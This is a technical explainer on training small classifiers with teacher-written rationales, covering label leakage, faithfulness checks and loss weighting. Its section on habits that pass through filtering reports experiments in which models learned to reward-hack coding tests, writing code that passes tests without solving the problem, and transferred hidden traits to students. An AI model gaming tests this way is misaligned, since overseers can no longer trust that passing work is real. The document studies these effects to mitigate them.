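A teacher that has seen the label may mention it even when its instructions discourage this. In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model 18,388 patient cases, each with its correct diagnosis, and told it not to use the diagnosis explicitly until the end. Its reasoning still contained phrases like "ground truth is X". For an 18-year-old with mild facial weakness, leg muscles that tired when swimming, and a slightly raised muscle enzyme level, the teacher went through the signs, then wrote that it thought the ground truth was nemaline myopathy, a muscle disease.

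Singh and colleagues trained two copies of a student with 1.5 billion parameters, one on the raw traces and the other on the same traces after a script had deleted the phrases that named the ground truth. In the myopathy case, the script removed only one sentence. Both students then had to diagnose 2,000 new cases from the description alone.

| | Raw traces | Label mentions deleted |
|---|---|---|
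| Correct diagnoses | 17.2% | 19.6% |
| Responses that claim to know the "ground truth" | 33.9% | about 0.2% |
| Self-corrections per response | 0.83 | 0.15 |

The student trained on raw traces had learned to state a ground truth it had not been given. When it did, it named the wrong disease 89.1% of the time and usually gave that disease as its diagnosis. It was right on only 2.7% of the cases where it had named a wrong ground truth, compared with 20.5% of those where it had named none. Part of that gap is due to the first group of cases being harder, since the other student got only 10.6% of them right. In the 74 cases where the phrase named the right disease, deletion seems to have lowered accuracy, since the raw-trace student scored 77% and the other 50%. But those may have been easy cases for a model inclined to guess those diseases.

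The overall gain of 2.4 points comes from one training run of each student, on a task that neither did well. A keyword search that copied the diagnosis of the most similar training case got 39.4% right, twice the better student's score. Singh and colleagues didn't train any student on blind traces or on labels alone, so the study doesn't establish whether showing the teacher the diagnosis helped.

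A student that writes no reasoning when deployed can't copy a false "ground truth" into its decision. Deleting the phrases is still sensible for train-time-only reasoning, because once a rationale states the label, the student can use it to predict much of the remaining text without finding the evidence in the input. But deletion doesn't change the reasons. Without its first sentence, the label-conditioned rationale for the scam call would still be about the bank's name and the caller's calm voice.

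### Hints for hard cases

Blind generation and hints can also be combined. In *HEAL*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) showed the teacher the answer only for problems it had struggled with. Their teacher, which had 32 billion parameters, found no correct solution to about 13% of hard contest problems, even in 64 attempts. To build a training set, they had it try 919 older contest problems 30 times each. If fewer than 15 attempts at a problem succeeded, the teacher tried another 30 times with the answer in its prompt.

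When at most one of the first 30 attempts had succeeded, they also repaired failed attempts from the point where the teacher's reasoning seemed to go wrong. To find that point, they measured the entropy of each step, which is high when the teacher spreads its probability over many possible next words. They found the largest rise between consecutive steps in the first third of the attempt, backed up one step, and had the teacher continue from there with the answer in view. The repaired attempt therefore still begins with reasoning the teacher wrote without seeing the answer.

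Zhang and colleagues expected some of the new traces to cheat by jumping to the known answer. They scored each step sₜ with a suspicion ratio,

Rₜ = PPL(sₜ) / (NLL(a after sₜ) + 0.01).

The perplexity (PPL) is high when a step is surprising. NLL is the negative logarithm of the probability the teacher gives the correct answer a after that step, so it is close to zero when the answer is obvious by then. An ordinary step might have a perplexity of 2 and leave an NLL of 1.5, for a ratio of about 1.3. An unexpected step with a perplexity of 8 that lowers the NLL to 0.03 has a ratio of more than 200. The method ignores the last two steps, which normally state the answer, and drops the 20% of traces with the highest peak ratios.

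Another language model then judged samples of 30 traces each. It found invalid reasoning or shortcuts in 1 of the blind traces, 5 of those with the answer in the prompt, and 8 of the repaired ones. After filtering, the 5 fell to 2 and the 8 to 3. The samples are small enough that these drops could be chance, but 17 of 30 rejected traces were bad, so the filter was clearly finding real problems. The other 13 were acceptable. A real insight can look like a shortcut, because both are surprising steps that settle the answer.

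With the full method, a student with 14 billion parameters averaged 58.9% over five tests, compared with 51.1% for blind generation with a matched number of attempts. Without the suspicion filter, the average was about 54%, so the hints helped even with some cheating left in the data. However, the method also presented the data in stages of increasing difficulty, which may account for part of the gain.

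Classifiers probably have less to gain. Zhang and colleagues trained students to write long solutions, so they couldn't use a problem without a trace, whereas a classification head can train on the label alone. The suspicion ratio also suits open-ended answers better than a choice between two labels. If the teacher already assigns "scam" a 95% probability from the transcript, the label's NLL is about 0.05 before the teacher writes any reasoning, and even an ordinary step with a perplexity of 2 scores over 30.

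### When the provider hides the reasoning

Many of the strongest models return only an answer or a short summary of their reasoning. The engineers can still ask such a model to explain its verdict in its answer, which is often enough for training a classifier. For students that need long reasoning traces, *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) uses a second model, which reads the prompt and the teacher's answer and writes a trace that could have led to that answer.

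This generator and the student both came from the Qwen family of open models. Wang took 10,000 conversations with a Qwen model whose reasoning was visible, hid the reasoning, and trained the generator to restore it. Wang also trained a critic model to distinguish real traces from generated ones, then trained the generator to produce traces the critic would classify as real. The generated traces are therefore in the style of the Qwen family, whichever model supplied the answers.

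Wang had both the answers and the real reasoning of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 5,000 programming tasks. A student with 9 billion parameters scored 64.6% and 52.4% on two coding tests after training on the real reasoning traces, and 68.3% and 59.5% after training on the invented ones. The invented traces seem to be better teaching material, possibly because their style was familiar to the student. But there was only one run of each, and the scores were erratic. The student trained on the real traces scored 66.5% on the first test early in training, then 33.5%, then 64.6% at the end. After training on traces that an existing method reconstructed from another model's answers, the student scored 3.7% and 6.6%.

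Wang also tested the students on three sets of general questions, which they answered without written reasoning. On each set, all the students scored within 1.6 points of each other, regardless of where their traces came from. This is the closest the experiment comes to testing train-time-only reasoning, but it isn't strong evidence because the training data was about programming and the questions weren't.

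These traces are post-hoc by design. A judge model rated them about as likely to be genuine as real Qwen traces (0.68 versus 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1), but that is a measure of style. Wang says the scores don't measure correctness and that the aim is to produce useful training text, not to reconstruct what the teacher did. A generator can work from a long program because the program contains many of the decisions that led to it. If the answer is the single word "scam", the generator can only write an ordinary label-conditioned rationale. Wang's paper also advertises a data service that supplies such traces, which is a reason to wait for someone else to repeat the result.

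### Checking that the reasons support the answer

A trace can end in the right answer without having produced it. In one case, the teacher reads the input x, works out a rationale r, and gets its answer y from the rationale. In the other, it recognises the answer straight away and then writes a rationale to suit. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, point out that the two can look identical in the data, since

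p(r | x) · p(y | x, r) = p(y | x) · p(r | x, y).

The left side describes a teacher that reasons first, and the right side one that answers first. Both give the same probability to every combination of rationale and answer, so comparing answers with labels can't tell them apart. Someone has to intervene, for example by cutting the rationale short or inserting a mistake into it, and check whether the teacher still gives the same answer.

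Ye and colleagues developed a more demanding test for mathematics problems. They had a language model turn each rationale into a short computer program, replace the numbers with those of a similar problem, and run it. The program can call a language model for steps that need general knowledge. They kept the rationale only if the program gave correct answers on enough similar problems, usually three. With one teacher, 86% of the mathematics examples passed the ordinary check on the final answer, but only 52% also passed this test.

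Ye and colleagues used the surviving rationales as examples in a prompt and didn't train a student on them. On the hardest set of altered maths problems, one model scored 65.3% with these rationales, up from 58.1% with rationales that had only passed the answer check. On the standard set, the gain was too small to distinguish from random variation. The method needs a supply of problems with the same structure, and the model that writes the programs may correct a faulty rationale while translating it. Ye and colleagues also acknowledge that passing their test is necessary but not sufficient for a rationale to be faithful.

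A student can learn from a post-hoc rationale as long as the reasons in it hold for the input. For example, a teacher may recognise the answer from memory and then write a method that also works on other problems, and the student can still learn that method. Whether the teacher actually used those reasons matters more when engineers read the rationales to find out why a label is wrong, or to check that the teacher isn't relying on something it shouldn't.

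A similar test is possible for scam calls, even though they have no formula to run. If a rationale relies on the caller telling the customer not to talk to branch staff, the engineers can change that line to an invitation to ring the branch and have the teacher judge the edited call blind. If the teacher's confidence in "scam" doesn't change across many such edits, the evidence it cites has little to do with its verdicts.

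Another approach is to make the teacher write better-supported rationales to begin with. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SCOTT*, looked at 100 rationales by GPT-3 and found that 37% didn't justify the answer and 42% added nothing to the question. Their remedy, *contrastive decoding*, runs the teacher twice for each word, once with the correct answer a* in the prompt and once with a wrong or empty answer a′. It picks the word t with the highest value of

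log P(t | a*) + log [P(t | a*) / P(t | a′)].

The second term raises the score of words that the correct answer makes more likely. Suppose the teacher can continue a rationale by mentioning either the caller's politeness or his warning about branch staff. Politeness has a probability of 0.20 whichever label is in the prompt, so it scores log 0.20, or −1.6. The warning has a probability of 0.10 with "scam" in the prompt and 0.01 with "legitimate", so it scores −2.3 + 2.3 = 0. The warning therefore scores higher than politeness, although it was the less likely continuation.

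Human raters found that 48% of ordinary rationales supported the answer, compared with 63% of those produced by contrastive decoding against a wrong answer. The raters agreed only moderately well, and some of the preferred rationales were still poor. In one, the reason given for a dozen pickles being bad for high blood pressure was that the recommended daily limit for sodium is 2,400 mg and the pickles contain about 0.5 g, but that is only 500 mg, well under the limit. Contrastive decoding makes a rationale specific to the label but doesn't ensure that it's true. It also needs the teacher's word probabilities, which providers of closed models often don't supply.

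Wang and colleagues combined this with *counterfactual training*. The teacher also wrote rationales for wrong answers, and the student learned to give those answers when it received the rationales. This discourages the student from ignoring its own reasoning. The students' rationales predicted their answers better, while the students' accuracy stayed about the same. The technique doesn't help a student that never reads a rationale before answering, and Wang and colleagues deliberately excluded such students.

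The same is true of half of the method in Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*, known as CoPeD. Their student trains on two tasks. Given a question, it writes a correct rationale and the answer. Given a question and a faulty rationale, it writes a corrected one. The other half of the method gives less weight to examples whose rationale and answer don't seem to belong together. If Lᵣ is the student's error in predicting the rationale and Lₐ its error in predicting the answer, the weight is proportional to

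exp(−(Lᵣ + Lₐ + |Lᵣ − Lₐ|) / τ),

where τ controls how sharply the weights differ. The sum in the inner brackets is always twice the larger of the two errors. An example therefore loses weight if either its rationale or its answer is hard to predict, and agreement between the two has no separate effect.

This weighting could work for a student that uses reasoning only during training, because it has both errors too. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the weighting raised a 7-billion-parameter student from 58.5% to 60.9%. The two training tasks alone gave 63.1%, and combining them with the weighting gave 69.8%. The danger is that unusual examples are also hard to predict, so calls with a new type of scam would lose weight along with the badly explained ones.

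Xie and colleagues sort rationales into correct and faulty by the teacher's final answer, and admit that flawed reasoning can still lead to a right answer. They also report better "faithfulness", but they measured it by whether a judge model thought the student's rationale supported its answer, so a neat post-hoc rationale would pass. In their comparison, SCOTT scored much lower than plain training on traces (43.1% against 58.5%), although they used a closed teacher and different tasks, and may have been able to reproduce only the counterfactual part of SCOTT.

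### Habits that pass through the filter

Rationales can also carry traits of the teacher that are unrelated to the task. The best-known demonstration is a 2025 experiment on *subliminal learning* by Cloud and colleagues, summarised in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). The researchers told the teacher in a prompt that it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue lists of numbers. A student fine-tuned on these lists, which never mentioned cats, sometimes showed the same obsession and answered a question about its favourite animal with cat puns.

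Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in several OpenAI models and also in an open model with 7 billion parameters. They did not see it when the teacher and student started from different base models, as is usual when a large commercial model teaches a small open one. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices instead of the original weights. It concentrates on open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The risk for a small classifier is therefore uncertain, and probably greatest when teacher and student come from the same family.

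*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) describes a more visible kind of transfer. In its experiment, a model could "hack" programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. The researchers generated solutions with a prompt that encouraged hacking, discarded every hack, and trained the model on the remaining honest solutions under a prompt without the encouragement. The trained model still hacked more than before.

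The likely cause is what the traces contained. According to an analysis added to *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, half of the traces mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noted that one of the tests was wrong. The filter checked only the solutions, so it kept these traces. One reader objected that discarding the hacks in itself made the training data different from the situations the model later faced. That is true, but filtering rationales by their final answer creates the same kind of mismatch.

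Azarbal, who led the work, later suggested that the traits are passed on both through suspicious reasoning and subliminally. Azarbal also noted that stricter filtering of the reasoning had reduced the problem in a related experiment but had not eliminated it. One test Azarbal proposed was to have another model rewrite every trace from the prompt and the output. That would remove the original teacher's habits but also make every rationale post-hoc, as in TraceForge.

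Label-conditioned generation involves a similar change of prompt. The teacher writes with the label in view and the student trains on the result without it, so whatever habit the hint encouraged can become the student's normal behaviour. A follow-up, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, found that removing an encouragement to misbehave before training strongly induced misbehaviour, while a suitable contrast in the other direction reduced it. These experiments didn't involve classifiers, but by the same logic, asking the scam teacher to weigh the evidence for both labels before it decides should help, even if the student never sees that instruction.

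A model that warns customers about scam calls can pick up a prejudice from the teacher's rationales. Suppose the teacher often lists a caller's poor English among its reasons. The labels may all be correct, and most of the other reasons sound, so every rationale passes the filter. Training on thousands of these rationales still pushes the student to represent how well the caller speaks, and it may then warn customers about genuine callers with an accent. Engineers can check for this before training by counting how often the rationales cite features that shouldn't affect the verdict. They can then remove those passages or regenerate the rationales.

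## Choosing the training objective

A network learns by adjusting its weights to reduce a *loss*, a number that is high when its outputs are far from the targets. For a label or a word, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct one. If the student gives "scam" a probability of 0.5 on a scam call, its loss is 0.69, and at 0.95 the loss is 0.05. The training objective is the formula that combines the losses for the label and the rationale. For train-time-only reasoning, this formula has to let the rationale change the weights without making the decision depend on the rationale's text, which the deployed student won't have.

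Adding the rationale to the student's input breaks this rule. *ShriNep@EEUCA 2026* (Karki, Kafle and Ghimire, 2026) did this for a classifier of toxic chat messages in an online tank game. A larger model wrote rationales for 5,000 of the training messages. The classifier read each rationale after its message during training, but in use it saw only the message. The paper's sample rationale names the correct category, so the classifier could have learned to copy the label from the rationale instead of looking for evidence in the message. It still outperformed a simpler classifier trained on the same messages (0.588 against 0.551 on a scale from 0 to 1), but it also had extra training targets for rare categories and for grouping similar messages. Karki and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell how much the rationales contributed.

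### Labels and rationales as separate tasks

Hsieh and colleagues made the rationale something the student writes, not something it reads. Their students were T5 models, which read one text and write another. Each training example became two tasks. If the input began with a "label" tag, the student had to write the label, and if it began with a "rationale" tag, the student had to write the teacher's rationale. (They call these tags task prefixes, which have nothing to do with the prefix of a stream.) In use, the student gets only the label tag and writes only the label. The objective is

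L = L_label + λ · L_rationale,

where each term is an average over the training examples and λ sets how much the rationales count. With λ = 0, this is the label-only baseline. The instructions for the project's code, as copied on Ecosyste.ms, an index of software, recommend giving both terms equal weight.

The teacher was PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model from 2022, prompted with about ten worked examples. The tests were e-SNLI (the sentence pairs of Camburu and colleagues), ANLI (harder pairs of the same kind), CQA (questions of everyday knowledge) and SVAMP (arithmetic word problems). Hsieh and colleagues also trained students to write the rationale and then the label as one sequence. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for students with 220 million parameters.

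| Test | Labels alone | Rationale, then label | Two separate tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 88.4 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| ANLI | 43.6 | 43.5 | 49.6 |
| CQA | 62.2 | 61.4 | 63.3 |
| SVAMP | 62.6 | 63.0 | 65.5 |

Separate tasks gave the best result on every test, but only the gain on ANLI is large. The gain on SVAMP amounts to about six of its 200 test problems, although the scores are averages over four training runs. The student models may also have had little arithmetic to do on SVAMP. In the paper's example of a word problem, the answer is the expression (11 × 15) − 16, so the student doesn't need to calculate the result.

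The savings in data varied even more. With rationales, the student needed only 12.5% of the e-SNLI examples to beat a label-only student trained on all 549,367 of them. It needed 25% on ANLI, 75% on CQA and 80% on SVAMP. The scam warner's data set of several thousand calls is closer in size to CQA and SVAMP, though the task is quite different.

In the best-known result, these students outperformed their teacher. A student with 770 million parameters beat PaLM on ANLI using 80% of the training data, while the same student trained on labels alone couldn't match PaLM even with all of it. A student with 220 million parameters was enough to beat PaLM on e-SNLI, but CQA required one with 11 billion. The comparison favours the students, since they had hundreds or thousands of labelled examples and PaLM had only the ones in its prompt. It shows that a small model trained for one task can beat a large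 general-purpose model at that task, but not that the small model reasons better.

Rationales from a weaker teacher, a model with 20 billion parameters, also helped, but less. They raised the ANLI score to 48.2%, which was most of the gain from PaLM's rationales (49.6%). On SVAMP they added less than half a point.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) later adapted this objective in *Efficient Toxic Content Detection by Bootstrapping and Distilling Large Language Models*. They dropped the rationale term, which the original formula applies to every example, wherever the teacher had chosen the wrong label. On one set of toxic and harmless statements, rationales raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter student from 85.0% to 87.5%, but raised a 220-million-parameter student's accuracy by only 0.3 points. A model small enough for a phone might therefore gain very little.

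*Beyond Answers* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2024) used two teachers, with a separate tag and weight for each. A student with 780 million parameters averaged 73.9% over six question-answering tests, compared with 70.3% for training on labels alone. The paper's version of Hsieh and colleagues' method, with one teacher, reached only 66.1%, worse than using no rationales. But a student trained to copy a teacher's labels scored about the same (65.4%), and the better teacher got only 64.5% of the questions right, so the one-teacher student may have been learning from the teacher's labels instead of the correct ones.

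### A separate output for the decision

The dual-head method of Xu and colleagues makes the decision with a separate output layer, the classification head, which reads only the input. A second head learns to predict the rationale.

The rationale affects the decision only through the layers that the two heads share. To predict its words, the second head relies on what those layers have worked out about the input. The joint objective is

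L = β · L_class + α · L_reason.

L_class is the average loss on the labels. L_reason is the average loss per token over the whole sequence, so it covers the input and the label as well as the rationale.

Xu and colleagues took their seven tasks from SuperGLUE, and the gains over label-only classifiers ranged from 0.6 to 4.2 points on the average score. The larger gains came mostly from very small data sets. The 3-billion-parameter Llama gained the most, and more than half of its improvement came from COPA, a test of cause and effect with 400 training examples, where its accuracy rose from 72.2% to 89.2%. For both 8-billion-parameter models, more than half of the gain came from CB, which has 250 training examples and 250 test examples. The 8-billion-parameter Llama got 12 more answers right on CB. Rationales may help most when there are few labels, but small data sets also make the results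 of single training runs less reliable.

Writing out reasoning slowed the 3-billion-parameter Llama from 631 queries per second to 4.4, and the models that did it were also less accurate. The two 8-billion-parameter models averaged 71.7% and 78.1% accuracy when trained only to write a rationale and then an answer, compared with about 86% for label-only classifiers on the same networks. The dual-head method was therefore faster here without losing accuracy, although a better-trained reason-then-answer student would have been a stronger baseline.

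Xu and colleagues tested whether the content of the rationales mattered by repeating the training on two Llama models, first without rationales and then with rationales from other examples.

| Training | Average, 8 billion parameters | Average, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Classification head alone | 86.3 | 77.3 |
| Both heads, correct rationales | 87.5 | 81.6 |
| Both heads, no rationales | 86.0 | 78.4 |
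| Both heads, rationales swapped | 82.5 | 65.1 |
| Both heads, rationales and labels swapped | 45.1 | 44.6 |

The most useful comparison is the version without rationales, which still trained the second head to predict the input and the label. That training accounts for about a quarter of the smaller model's gain. Adding the rationales improved the smaller model by 3.1 points and the larger one by 1.5.

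Swapping the rationales hurt performance, so the benefit can't come simply from training on more text. But a swapped rationale is worse than a neutral one, because it teaches the network to expect text unrelated to the input. Scores on some single tasks also collapsed, which the averages don't show. More than half of the smaller model's drop came from a reading-comprehension task, on which its score fell from 85.9 to 11.2 by one measure. When the labels were swapped too, scores fell to roughly chance. That would happen if the classification head was also learning from the swapped labels, in which case this control provides little evidence about rationales.

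Xu and colleagues gave the teacher, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correct label and asked it for two to five sentences justifying that label, without words such as "yes" or "true". The resulting rationales were conditioned on the label but didn't state it, and they still helped the student. They didn't train a student on rationales from a teacher that hadn't seen the label, so their results don't show whether those would have been better.

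Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether to show the teacher the answer. According to *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), doing so lowered students' scores on a mathematics test by 16.2 points, but those students had to write out their reasoning. Tian and colleagues trained students that could answer without writing any reasoning, and these scored 0.6 to 3.4 points higher on all six tests when the teachers had seen the answers. Those teachers were weak, so without filtering, many of the rationales they wrote without seeing the answer would have argued for a wrong one. With a strong teacher and a filter, hiding the answer might well work better for such students too.

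*LARF* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used two heads in a much larger experiment at Tencent, the Chinese internet company. The model grades how well a web page answers a search query, using a six-point scale. The researchers had about 300,000 examples for training and 16,000 for testing. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write rationales before its grades, then converted it to a classifier in several ways.

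| How the model gives its grade | Correct grades | Time per page |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a rationale first | 49.35% | 5.68 s |
| Classification head, further training on labels alone | 48.95% | 0.71 s |
| Classification head, further training on labels and rationales | 50.65% | 0.82 s |
| The same, with four more heads for aspects such as timeliness | 50.98% | 0.97 s |

Continuing to train on rationales improved the result by 1.7 points. Chance variation in a test of this size wouldn't easily explain that difference, though Tang and colleagues don't report repeated training runs. The model in the second row had already learned from rationales, so it isn't a true label-only baseline. The difference suggests that a network loses some of what it learns from rationales if the last stage of training uses only labels.

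The teacher model generated these rationales without access to the human grades, and its own grades matched them on only about half of the test set. If it did no better on the training data, many rationales supported a different grade from the label, yet they still helped. Neighbouring grades share a lot of evidence, so a rationale for a 3 may be nearly right for a 4. A rationale for labelling a scam call "legitimate" would be much more misleading.

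The speed-up was only 6 to 8 times, far less than Xu and colleagues reported. Web pages are long, and both kinds of model have to process them. The times are also hard to interpret, since a few extra heads should add almost no time to a pass through a model of this size.

### How a long rationale can swamp the label

A label may be a single token, while a rationale often has dozens, so how the losses are added up matters a great deal. Suppose the student reads a scam call and gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. It gives each of the rationale's 60 tokens a probability of about 0.22, for a loss of 1.5 per token, or about 90 in total.

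| How the losses combine | Label | Rationale | Label's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over all tokens | 0.69 | 90 | 0.8% |
| Average over all 61 tokens | 0.011 | 1.48 | 0.8% |
| Separate averages, λ = 1 | 0.69 | 1.5 | 32% |
| Separate averages, λ = 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 48% |

Averaging the loss over all the tokens together doesn't change the balance between the label and the rationale, because it divides both by the same number. The label gets a fair share of the loss only if the rationale's loss is averaged separately, over its own tokens.

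Suppose the student gives "scam" a probability of 0.05 when the call is a scam. Raising this to 0.95 would reduce the loss by 2.94. In the plain sum, the student could get the same reduction by improving its loss on each rationale token from 1.5 to 1.45, which it might do just by learning phrases the teacher often uses. With separate averages and λ = 1, even predicting the rationale perfectly would reduce the loss by only 1.5, about half as much as correcting the label.

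Shares of the loss somewhat overstate the problem, because the weights change according to the gradient, and gradients from different tokens partly cancel. If 60 tokens had gradients of equal size in unrelated directions, the sum would be about √60, or 8, times as large as one of them. That would still be large compared with the gradient from a single label.

The imbalance is often greater than in this example. *DICE* (2025) reports about 135 rationale tokens per answer token on a set of mathematics problems. Agand (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector*, calls the effect "loss dilution". Agand's model checks financial answers, giving its verdict before its analysis. The training signal from the verdict was so much weaker than the signal from the analysis that Agand had to increase the verdict's weight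 drastically. According to *Balanced Thinking* (2026), a wrong answer may barely change the total loss. Engineers should therefore plot the label loss and the rationale loss separately, and choose between training runs by label accuracy.

The usual remedy is to average the loss over each part separately. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) does this for the reasoning and the answer, weighting them equally. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) separates the parts further, because the punctuation of a structured output can also outweigh a safety label. *Balanced Thinking* starts with more weight on the reasoning and gradually lowers it during training. All three papers deal with students that write out their reasoning, so better reasoning can lead to a better answer. For a student that outputs only a label, predicting the rationale well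 has no value in itself.

Even with separate averages, you still have to choose the weight, and the same value can have different effects in different objectives. In the dual-head objective, the reasoning average includes the input tokens. With a 300-token input and a 60-token rationale, only about a sixth of L_reason comes from the rationale, so α = 1 gives the rationale much less weight than λ = 1 does in the two-task objective. The difference is small when the input is short.

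The right weight also depends on the model and the task. Xu and colleagues found that α = β = 1 was best for three of their four models. For the fourth, which had 4 billion parameters, these weights gave an average of 83.6, below the 84.5 from training on labels alone, while halving α gave 85.1. Tian and colleagues tried weights from 0.01 to 3 and found that long biomedical questions needed a lower weight than short questions of everyday knowledge. In both studies, too much weight on the rationales reduced accuracy. It therefore makes sense to start with separate averages and try weights such as 0.1, 0.5 and 1, always including zero.

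### Comparing the options

With separate tasks or separate heads, the student predicts the rationale from the input alone. Agand used a simpler arrangement that puts the rationale after the label in a single sequence, so the deployed student can stop once it has written the label. This needs no new layers, but the student predicts the rationale with the label already in its context. If the rationale is little more than various rewordings of "this is a scam", the student can predict it from the label and learn nothing more about the call. Experiments on the position of the rationale test how much this matters, and they belong with the question of why rationales help at all.

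The engineers can also train on rationales first and then on labels. Camburu and colleagues did something similar when they reused part of an explanation-trained model on other tasks, with mixed results. Training in two stages avoids having to weight the two objectives against each other in one loss, but the second stage may undo some of the first, as seems to have happened at Tencent.

Some students can't generate text, such as a network that takes in raw audio and outputs only a fraud score. *Distill Globally, Adapt Locally* (2026) describes an objective that would suit them, though its own task is product recommendation. A text encoder turns each rationale into a vector r, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A temporary layer on the student produces a vector r̂ of the same length, and the loss is the squared distance ‖r̂ − r‖². Engineers discard the layer after training. Each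 rationale counts as one target, regardless of its length, but a single vector may lose the details that made the rationale useful.

| Option | What the student needs | Cost | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks with tags | The ability to write text | The student reads each training input twice | Good rationales under one tag, no better labels under the other |
| Two heads | A network in which no position sees later ones, and a small extra layer | Longer training sequences | Labels get worse as the rationale's weight rises |
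| Rationale after the label | The ability to write text | Longer training sequences | The total loss falls but the labels don't improve |
| Rationales first, labels later | A network that can train on both in turn | A second round of training | An early lead over the label-only baseline disappears |
| Rationale as a vector | A temporary extra layer | Encoding each rationale once | Nearly the same vector for every call with the same label |

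Two heads are probably the best choice for a scam warner that reads a live transcript, because the classification head can give a score without generating text, and engineers can apply it at several points in a call if they add a loss for each prefix. The restriction on what each position can see is essential when the model reads the input and the rationale as one sequence. Many small text classifiers let every position see all the others, so the classification head would see the rationale during training but not on real calls. Engineers who want to use one of these classifiers should give it only the input and attach a temporary text decoder, or use the vector objective.

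## Why reasoning in training helps a model that does not reason

If a student model writes no rationales when it is used, training on them can help it only by changing its weights. There are four main explanations of how this helps.

One explanation is that predicting the rationale improves the network's *representations*, the numbers in which each layer encodes the input. To predict that the teacher's rationale will mention branch staff, the scam warner has to encode that the caller mentioned them, and it can then use that detail in its decision too. Rationales might also make learning easier by leading the network to a solution it wouldn't find from answers alone, as the running sum did in Bai and colleagues' multiplication experiments. Longer sequences might also help by giving the network more positions in which to compute. The most modest explanation is that a rationale supplies a few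 words that link the input to the label, and the reasoning around them doesn't matter.

If a few words of reasoning are enough, engineers can use short rationales from a cheap teacher, but if the benefit comes from extra computation, a student that makes only one pass will mostly miss it.

### Information available only in training

In 2009, Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist introduced *learning using privileged information*, a theory of inputs that a model has in training but not in use. *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) illustrates it with a classifier for biopsy images. Each training example has an image x, an oncologist's report x\* and a label y, "cancerous" or "healthy". In use, the classifier gets only the image.

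The theory predicts that a good teacher reduces the number of examples a student needs. With n training examples, the gap between a classifier's error in training and its error on new cases shrinks roughly as 1/n^α, where α ranges from ½ for hard problems to 1 for problems the classifier can solve without any training errors. At the fast rate, 1,000 examples shrink the gap about as much as a million do at the slow rate. A report that explains the difficult images might move the student towards the fast rate.

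Lopez-Paz and colleagues proposed a method in three steps. A teacher model learns to predict y from x\*. It then gives each training example a soft label s, such as "80% cancerous". Finally, the student f learns from the image by minimising

(1 − λ) · loss(y, f(x)) + λ · loss(s, f(x)),

where λ sets how much it imitates the teacher. They decided against having the student reconstruct the report, because writing an oncologist's report from an image is probably harder than classifying the image. That is a reasonable objection to training on rationales. But a student that uses reasoning only in training doesn't have to write good rationales, as long as trying to predict them improves its weights.

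They tested the method on artificial data, with 200 training examples of 50 numbers each and a simple linear student.

| What the teacher knows | Student without the teacher | Student with the teacher | Classifier that keeps the teacher's information |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far each example is from the boundary between the classes | 88% | 95% | 96% |
| Which 3 of the 50 numbers matter, the same 3 every time | 89% | 97% | 98% |
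| The 50 numbers without the noise that the student sees | 68% | 70% | 90% |
| Which 3 numbers matter, a different 3 each time | 55% | 56% | 96% |

The second row is the most like a rationale. The three numbers are already in the student's input, so the teacher only shows the student which of its inputs matter. Similarly, a teacher that has read only the transcript of a scam call can't add facts about the call, but it can use its knowledge of fraud to pick out the important ones. The third row shows that a student can't learn to use information that its input doesn't contain. In the last row, the student would have needed a rule for finding the right three numbers in each example, and a linear model couldn't express one. A neural network might learn such a rule, but probably not from 200 examples.

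Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, are sceptical of the whole approach. They repeated the experiment in the first row with more data. The student without a teacher improved from 87% with 200 examples to 94% with 1,000 and 95% with 2,000, by which point the teacher made no difference. In other published experiments, they closed the gap by training the ordinary model longer or by replacing the privileged information with a constant. On four real data sets, from fields including online shopping, health care and aviation, the leading methods did no better than a model without privileged information. They also argue that the mathematical proofs either assume knowledge passes to the student or apply only to very simple models.

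The methods they tested gave the extra information to a teacher model or a second head as input. None trained a student to predict free text, so the criticism doesn't directly apply to rationales. It does fit some of the evidence, since Xu and colleagues saw their largest gains on tasks with 250 to 400 training examples. A gain from rationales is more convincing if it remains when the label-only baseline gets more data and training.

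### Putting the rationale after the answer

*Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2024) is the most detailed attempt to find out what in a rationale helps. The teacher had 7 billion parameters, and the students were three older models with 1 to 2 billion: the largest GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B. The tests were multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, elementary science and simple physical comparisons. Each student learned to write either the rationale and then the label, or the label and then the rationale. The label-first order, which Agand also used, allows reasoning to be used only in training.

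The table shows how GPT-2 did on CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question.

| What GPT-2 trained on | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Label alone | 63.1% |
| Rationale, then label | 67.2% |
| Shuffled rationale, then label | 34.6% |
| Label, then rationale | 70.9% |
| Label, then shuffled rationale | 69.6% |
| Label, then 15 key words from the rationale | 71.3% |
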